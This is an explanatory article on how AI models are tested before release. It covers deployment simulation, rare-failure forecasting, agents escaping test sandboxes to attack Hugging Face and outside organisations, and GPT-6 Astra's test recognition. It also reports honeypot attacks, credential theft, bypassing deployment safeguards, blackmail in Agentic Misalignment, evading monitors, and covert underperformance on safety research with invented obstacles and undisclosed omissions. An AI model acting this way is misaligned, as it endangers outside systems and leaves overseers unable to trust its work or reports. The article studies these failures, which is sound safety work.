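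Single-question tests also miss gradual escalation, as in the romance scam. If a model gives an inappropriate reply 2% of the time, independently at each turn, it will give at least one in about a third of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). Real escalation is probably worse, since each request makes the model more likely to go along with the next. Kumari says Anthropic addresses this by having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate reply at any point.

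Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that scores also vary with whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and with how the answer options are arranged. A model asked to choose between praising a friend for skipping meals and expressing concern will probably choose concern, but it might still write cheerful affirmations about skipping meals if a user asked for them. A model that tends to pick the first option will score higher when the right answer comes first.

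AI graders can shift scores too. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that they may favour longer answers or models from their own developer. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises testers to check automated grades against human experts and report how often they agree. It also suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions. If a model passes 90% of 100 items, its score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so a rival that passes 86% may be just as good. With 1,000 items, the margin shrinks to about two points.

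### When a quick correction is enough

There is a good case for releasing updates and fixing them quickly. OpenAI argues that tests will not catch everything, and that real use helps reveal subtle problems such as a change in tone. Holding a model back for testing also deprives people of its improvements, and the tests may find nothing. In April the company still had the old version, and it fully withdrew the update about five days after starting the release.

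This approach works when faults are found quickly and the damage can be repaired. The April update agreed with users so blatantly that they noticed within a weekend, but a slight tendency to agree could have gone unnoticed for months. Even a few days are enough to reach many vulnerable people. If the shares were the same in April as in October, about 750,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have shown signs of suicidal planning in the week of the update. An apology and a better model a week later do not undo the harm to someone who has followed bad advice and stopped their medication or attempted suicide.

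At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Some cases involved other models, and the link does not prove that the conversations caused the deaths. In one lawsuit, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died in April 2025, claim that ChatGPT confirmed his suicidal thoughts and helped him write a note, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The claim concerns GPT-4o in general, and nothing shows that the April update played a part. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o could not fix faults that version already had.

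Popularity can make a model harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that the old model had been more personable and human, according to Surge AI. OpenAI was still able to retire GPT-4o later, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

The case for a quick release also depends on what users lose by waiting. In April 2025 they already had a working version of GPT-4o, and a few more weeks without the update would have done them little harm. That was reason enough to hold it back while OpenAI found out what was bothering the testers.

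## Forecasting a model's behaviour by replaying past conversations

OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update showed whether users liked the new replies, but it required exposing those users to the new model. A developer can instead run a new model on past user conversations. No user receives these replies, so the developer can generate hundreds of thousands of them, search them for faults and estimate how common each fault will be after release.

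OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It announced the method in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and the company's researchers give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
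2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each known kind, a grader (an AI model with fixed instructions) checks the replies. The share it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

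Suppose that last month someone asked ChatGPT about train times and then whether a delay entitled them to a refund. The new model is given the conversation through the refund question and writes its own answer. If the model claims to have checked a website it never opened in 30 of every 100,000 replayed replies, the forecast rate for that fault is 30 per 100,000.

Each replay covers a single reply, because simulating longer exchanges did not meaningfully improve the results in early experiments. The fifth step is unusual for a safety test because it involves a forecast about ordinary use, such as 30 per 100,000, that can turn out to be wrong. A red team's failure rate is not an estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

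### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify people. The conversations involved four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing search results.

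The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved their software and replaced those forecasts on 20 April. The final forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. However, OpenAI did not have the final forecasts when it decided to release the model.

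These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
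| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The model began to misreport its tools three times as often, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly. The forecast for emotional reliance, which is similar to the problem with GPT-4o, was much too low.

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which faults would become more or less common. They compared it with a set of adversarial prompts that OpenAI already uses for its system cards, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the adversarial prompts in seven (54%).

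This is a good result, but the sample is small. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4, where the simulation was right all four times and the adversarial prompts were right twice. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The prompts had not elicited such content from any of the models, so they could not be used to detect a change. The 13 cases exclude emotional reliance because the adversarial prompts did not cover it.

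Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But some faults are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with the actual rates. In the study's published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the model's actual rates, while the old rates from GPT-5.2 have a correlation of about 0.87 with them.

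The simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time. The simulation had a slight lead until the researchers corrected a copying error. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was.

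OpenAI points out that the simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That comparison favours the simulation, since assuming no change must do badly on cases chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which cases will change. Still, a developer who assumes that nothing will change can never get a warning. The forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools three times as often could justify delaying a release.

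### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, earning credit in training in a way the developers did not intend. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

An error like this could arise because people had started asking for different things or because the replay differed from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Since the model and the users' messages were the same, any remaining gap had to come from the replay itself. Differences in the replay explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was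 that they had generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected.

Forecast errors caused by engineering faults are easier to fix than those caused by unpredictable public behaviour. But a developer who reads 20 forecasts just before a release cannot tell which one is wrong by a factor of 20. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

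The audit for unknown faults did better on calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulated release of that model, they detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the real release. However, this is only one success, found in retrospect, and the fault was fairly common.

### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations also look more real than written tests, which is an advantage because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The researchers gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or from a test. The copies classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and 5.1% of replayed ones. In each of six groups of traditional tests, they classed between 98.9% and 100% as tests.

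The detector often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework. The reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering mentioned being tested for good behaviour in 27% of one group of tests for scheming, but in less than 0.02% of both real and replayed conversations.

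### What a replay leaves out

The forecasts depend on the graders. Because the researchers use the same graders before and after release, a forecast can match the outcome even when both are wrong. If a grader detects only half of a model's lies in both the replay and real use, the forecast will match the measured rate, but the true rate will be twice as high. Some graders also need to read the model's reasoning to detect deception, and they would become less useful if future models learned to hide their intentions there.

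Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a new model can fulfil them. If a model gains the ability to manage a bank account, last month's traffic will contain few attempts to make it move money. Even without such a change, the mix of conversations keeps shifting. The rate of the typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next.

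Researchers outside the company do not have its conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, released with the users' consent. They replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. On average the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is enough for a rough outside check on a company's claims, at least for chat, but WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations and may be less useful for forecasting how other companies' models behave.

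The replays are also far too few to reveal tail risk. Suppose a model has a catastrophic failure in one conversation in ten million. The chance that at least one appears in a million replays is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

So about nine times in ten, the researchers would not see the failure. By the rule of three used for self-driving cars, they would need 30 million clean replays to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in ten million. At that rate, the failure would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, and it continues to use red teams and targeted tests for rarer dangers.

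### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast rare failures before anyone sees one. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that usually produces a refusal might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by generating many replies to the prompt or, for one specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

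This reveals more than a count of failures. A thousand prompts may all produce safe replies, yet some will have come much closer to failing than others. A larger set of prompts will usually contain a riskier worst prompt, and Jones and colleagues found that the risk grows in a regular way. If *p* is the elicitation probability that only the riskiest one in *n* prompts reaches, then for large *n*

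−ln *p* ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The formula means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-10⁶ chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 would produce a harmful reply about one time in 460 (an exponent of about 2.67), and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60 (about 1.78). A tester who had tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful replies.

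Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models of the time. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts that sought dangerous information to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure a developer who should be worried. The method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

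The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts people will send after release. It also assumes that the pattern among the ten riskiest prompts continues well beyond them, so a few unlucky draws can distort the forecast. Finally, it assumes that attackers do not learn, but real attackers change their wording when a prompt fails and share the versions that succeed. The largest extrapolation the researchers tested was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold.

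*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies using fewer samples. Testers alter a copy of the model to make harmful replies more likely, sample its replies, and then correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a particular harmful reply one time in ten, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is one in a million. Testers can learn this from a few dozen replies instead of several million, but they still have to think of the prompt.

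### When a realistic test needs real tools

To replay a chat, researchers mainly need its text. An *agent*, an AI model that carries out long tasks with tools, may open files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. A faithful replay would have to restore those files, programs and computers to their state at the time, which is often impossible in practice. Researchers could make the test realistic by connecting the new model to live systems, but the model could then cause the leaks and damage that the test is meant to forecast.

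OpenAI's compromise is to have a second AI model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4 and used them to simulate the internal release of GPT-5.5. The imitator could consult the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then tried to pick the real record from a pair of one real and one simulated. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, about the 50% expected from guessing. Testers are looking for new behaviour, but the original record helps less when the new model approaches a task very differently from the old one.

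Imitated tools are also a poor way to measure hacking skill. If a model tries a new kind of attack, an AI model imitating the target cannot reliably predict whether it would work. Testers therefore let models attack real software in closed environments, and switch off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that models had reached the real internet during such tests.

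Models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release broke out of an OpenAI test environment that had no direct internet access. They then compromised Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

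Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

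OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. In one case, the models reached several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, 15 outside computers ran malicious software that a model had published. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the environment. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records its first check had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

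Six failures in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If the failures had been spread evenly, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one. But four of the six came from the same exercise, so a tester who happened to choose that exercise might have found the problem quickly.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It has since concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and were reckless in pursuing their task. Its checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. The company had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the exercise's bounds.

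On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a stronger barrier would not have helped.

Both companies then paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several (Nolan, 2026). They also put new limits on testing. Anthropic now wants hacking tests to run without internet access by default. It also wants testers to check the environment before every test, confirm that each exercise has a solution, tell the model which systems are off limits, and stop any run that strays. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably catch and stop a run that goes out of bounds. OpenAI has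 restricted internet access and requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every tool-using evaluation of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's lapse of 20 September showed that the new limits can still fail.

The limits make testing safer but less like real use. A model that behaves well after clear instructions about which systems to leave alone may behave worse for a user who gives none. Tests without safeguards can instead make a model look worse than it would be in real use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

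Anthropic has since rebuilt the situation that led Mythos 5 to publish malicious software, without a connection to the outside world. It reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore doesn't know how often they would do the same on the real internet, and it could not safely connect them to find out.

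## GPT-6 Astra and the trouble with models that recognise tests

OpenAI had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the company's tests of whether it would stay within its limits. But it also recognised tests more often, so its better results did not necessarily mean that it had improved.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's August pause of some Astra work as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development because of its hacking skills. By the time Astra was released, OpenAI had concluded that it was at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model with these abilities can do serious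 damage if it oversteps its instructions.

### The case that Astra was better aligned

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra better *aligned* than Sol, which roughly means that it more reliably did what people wanted and kept to the limits they set. The main evidence from ordinary work, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), was a deployment simulation in which Sol and Astra each continued the same 54,218 tasks that staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

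A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), so Astra's rate was 53% lower. Neither received a flag at level 4.

This difference is unlikely to be luck, because two models equally prone to misbehave would rarely split 107 flags as unevenly as 34 to 73. But the counts are small, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

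In one of the 34 cases, an employee asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, an employee wanted to deploy emergency changes that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

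OpenAI also tested how the models respond to restrictions and temptations. It ran these tests without the outer safeguards that protect the public product.

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target in a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
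| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The planted target is a *honeypot*, a trap that tempts a model to misbehave. OpenAI built this one after the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises involved in that incident. It put a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Sol often attacked the service when it was stuck, but Astra never did. Astra solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

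### How much a pass is worth

Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. OpenAI calls reasoning about how one will be graded or monitored *metagaming*. If a model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test, OpenAI calls it *oversight gaming*. A shop assistant who wonders whether a customer is a mystery shopper is metagaming, and this becomes oversight gaming if the assistant is polite only because of that suspicion.

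It makes sense that models learn to do this, because in training they work through huge numbers of graded artificial tasks, and guessing what the grader rewards can raise their scores. OpenAI saw metagaming increase slightly during Astra's training, though the amount varied with the kind of task.

The percentages are based only on what Astra wrote down, and its written reasoning is less informative than that of earlier models. Astra can do more without writing any reasoning, and it is less likely to write down anything incriminating when it misbehaves. It also has more control over what it writes. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that when researchers told models to change the form of their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes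 evade its monitors when instructed to do so. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is now weaker evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

A short calculation shows why recognition makes a good score less valuable. Suppose a tester thinks a new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or merely *test-wise*, meaning that it behaves well mainly when it detects a test. A trustworthy model passes a certain test 99% of the time and a test-wise one passes 95% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

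P(trustworthy | pass) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%

The tester started at 50% and has learned almost nothing from the pass. A failure would be much more informative, cutting the probability of trustworthiness to about 17%. If the untrustworthy model couldn't recognise the test and passed only 40% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 71%, and four passes in a row would raise it above 95%.

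For the model that recognises tests, reaching 95% would take about 72 passes in a row, and that assumes the result of each test is independent of the others. If the tests all share a clue, such as a company with only one employee, a model that detects it once will probably detect it every time, so passes after the first may add little evidence.

Recognition can also make a new version of a model look safer than the last when it is not. A model might misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will see it misbehave 9% of the time. If a later version recognises 55% of tests, they will see 4.5%. The measured rate has halved, but both versions misbehave 10% of the time when the public uses them.

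Test recognition seems unlikely to explain all of Astra's 53% reduction. If recognition always prevented serious misbehaviour and Astra was otherwise no better than Sol, Astra would have had to recognise about 55% of the simulated tasks as tests while mentioning this in under 10%. That is possible for a model that can think without writing, but it is a strong assumption. The simulation was also fairly convincing, since Sol mistook the simulated record for the real one in 42.6% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

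Astra could also have received fewer flags just by writing down less of its reasoning, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulation from the models' chains of thought. This matters most for subtle faults, such as a misleading summary of the work. A deleted database is visible whatever the model writes, and OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors can catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone.

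### What critics and outside testers found

Some critics suspect that Astra learned to recognise a particular kind of trap, because the gains were largest on two tests that resemble the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked neighbouring systems and left one another messages. The rates of attacking the planted target and obeying a message board both fell from over half to zero. The improvement was smaller in more ordinary settings. Serious flags in the coding simulation fell by about half, and unwanted outcomes in the workplace setting, under the usual rules, fell from 8.0% to 3.0%.

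OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to address such doubts. It said it had not built training exercises to match the honeypot test or reproduce the incident, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It wrote the tests involving the automated reviewer and the warnings after Astra finished training, so the model can't have practised on them. But OpenAI added that a result of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use, and that the honeypot test provides little evidence about other kinds of task.

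The pattern also has a more innocent explanation, which is that a model that was really improving might learn the clear rules first. Breaking into a server next door is plainly out of bounds, but it is often unclear whether a colleague would mind if an assistant borrowed a key to finish a job. Recognising a trap also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Sol's reasoning included speculation about the honeypot, yet Sol still attacked it in more than half of the runs.

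Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days of access to a near-final version of Astra. In one exercise, the model had to label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra appeared to do much better than Sol, falsifying labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It falsified none in a further 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

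Apollo declined to draw that conclusion. Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo wrote that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model’s alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. This illustrates the Bayesian point, since Apollo's tests could no longer do much to show whether Astra was trustworthy.

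AISI, the British government's testing body, got results that suggest the opposite. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where other AI models imitated every tool. Earlier attempts at the exercises had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the exercise or carry out a *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

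Astra sometimes created fake identities, made helpful contributions to a software project to win its developers' trust, and then tried to slip in malicious code. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they more clearly ruled the internet out, it attacked them in 2 of 500. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Financial Express reports that in AISI's later figures, Astra completed a full simulated attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

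Astra looked far safer than Sol in OpenAI's honeypot test and considerably more dangerous in AISI's. Both tests used hard hacking problems that tempted the model to leave the permitted area. Astra may have learned to leave nearby servers alone without learning the broader rule, as the critics would expect. It may also have attacked AISI's targets because it realised they were imaginary. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that possibility and sometimes identified real mistakes in the simulation.

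AISI accepts that its results would be notably weaker evidence if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that a target is simulated. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly decided that real systems were fake and then attacked them. A model that behaves badly when it thinks it is in a simulation is therefore safe only if it never mistakes the real world for one. AISI was running further experiments on how much Astra's doubts about whether a situation is real affected its actions.

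### Hiding the test from the model

Researchers can find out how much recognising a test matters by changing whether a model believes it is in one and seeing whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI's check on the coding simulation instead just excluded the cases in which a model had mentioned a test, and the remaining cases may have differed from those in other ways.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. They told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is a correlation, because the model decided for itself whether the situation was real. A model already inclined to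 behave well might have been more willing to call the situation a test.

Later that year, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to recognising an artificial situation, then suppressed those patterns during alignment tests. According to the model's system card, it misbehaved more in some tests, though generally still no more than its predecessors. Recognising the tests therefore seems to have accounted for some of its good behaviour, but not all of it. However, the researchers may not have found every relevant pattern, and suppressing one can disturb other parts of the model's thinking.

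In related work in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo studied *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They altered the written reasoning of two OpenAI models and found evidence that recognising a test made covert actions less common and that failing to recognise one made them more common. This technique becomes less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Astra has moved in that direction.

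### Less effort on safety research

A model that recognises a test can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. If it does so in a test of capability, it looks weaker than it is, and its developer may give it fewer safeguards than it needs. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

OpenAI's staff had already seen similar behaviour in ordinary work. On 20 August, two weeks before the release, the company learned that Astra was adding unnecessary preconditions to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and claiming obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly with a different model. OpenAI published its investigation on 4 November and called the fault *covert underperformance*, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra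 异常行为*. AISI had found no sabotage of safety research when it tested Astra before the release.

It is hard to prove that a model isn't trying, because nobody knows how well it could have done. OpenAI addressed this by giving Astra pairs of programming projects whose code did exactly the same thing. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version appeared to be safety research and the other appeared to be research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's researchers then scored the work against a hidden checklist. Since the two versions were equally difficult, any difference in scores had to come from how Astra responded to the description.

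Astra completed about 10% of the checklist for the safety version and 16% for the other, so it did roughly 40% less when the work appeared to help with safety. Sol showed almost no gap. OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see what explained the difference.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
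| Also without any sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap came from runs in which Astra neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. The gap nearly disappeared once OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra expressed even a passing ethical worry. That links the worries to the poor work, but it doesn't prove they caused it.

Staff saw the same thing in daily use, though less often. In 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without saying so, compared with 0.11% of capability research requests. When one researcher asked for data that included a grading model's reasoning, Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. The 0.25% is probably an underestimate. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* by the AI commentator thezvi, most of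 the sessions that first worried the researchers contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag them as misaligned.

OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious. Much safety research looks sinister out of context because it can involve teaching a model to cheat or finding ways past a safeguard. When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. They found no sign in Astra's reasoning that it was hiding its abilities, trying to influence a release or deliberately obstructing safety research.

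The researchers could not establish how the habit arose. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. In at least some tests, one of the graders used at that stage rated quiet underperformance above both open refusal and full effort. One set of training examples also made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they could do. When the researchers subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model, the gap disappeared, but further experiments did not show that the examples alone had caused it. OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra had motives it never wrote down.

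Researchers disagreed about how alarming this was. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules, and had no grand scheme. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, also thought that safety research resembles the tasks models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse openly. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to roon that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, took the surprise as a sign that developers don't understand their models and should back off.

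Roon's explanation fits the evidence better than a plot does, especially the effect of telling Astra to be careful. But the harm doesn't depend on the motive. Developers increasingly use AI models to build and run safety tests. If one of these models drops the hardest cases from a test without reporting it, the next system will look safer than it is, and researchers may conclude that a promising method doesn't work when nobody has properly tried it.

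### One model withheld between two releases

OpenAI made three decisions about Astra models in eleven weeks. The first was to release GPT-6 Astra with its strongest hacking functions restricted. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor, but was confident in releasing the model because alignment tests showed that Astra respected restrictions more than Sol did. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. On release day, the company's chief scientist indicated that such monitoring was getting more difficult, according to FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns*.

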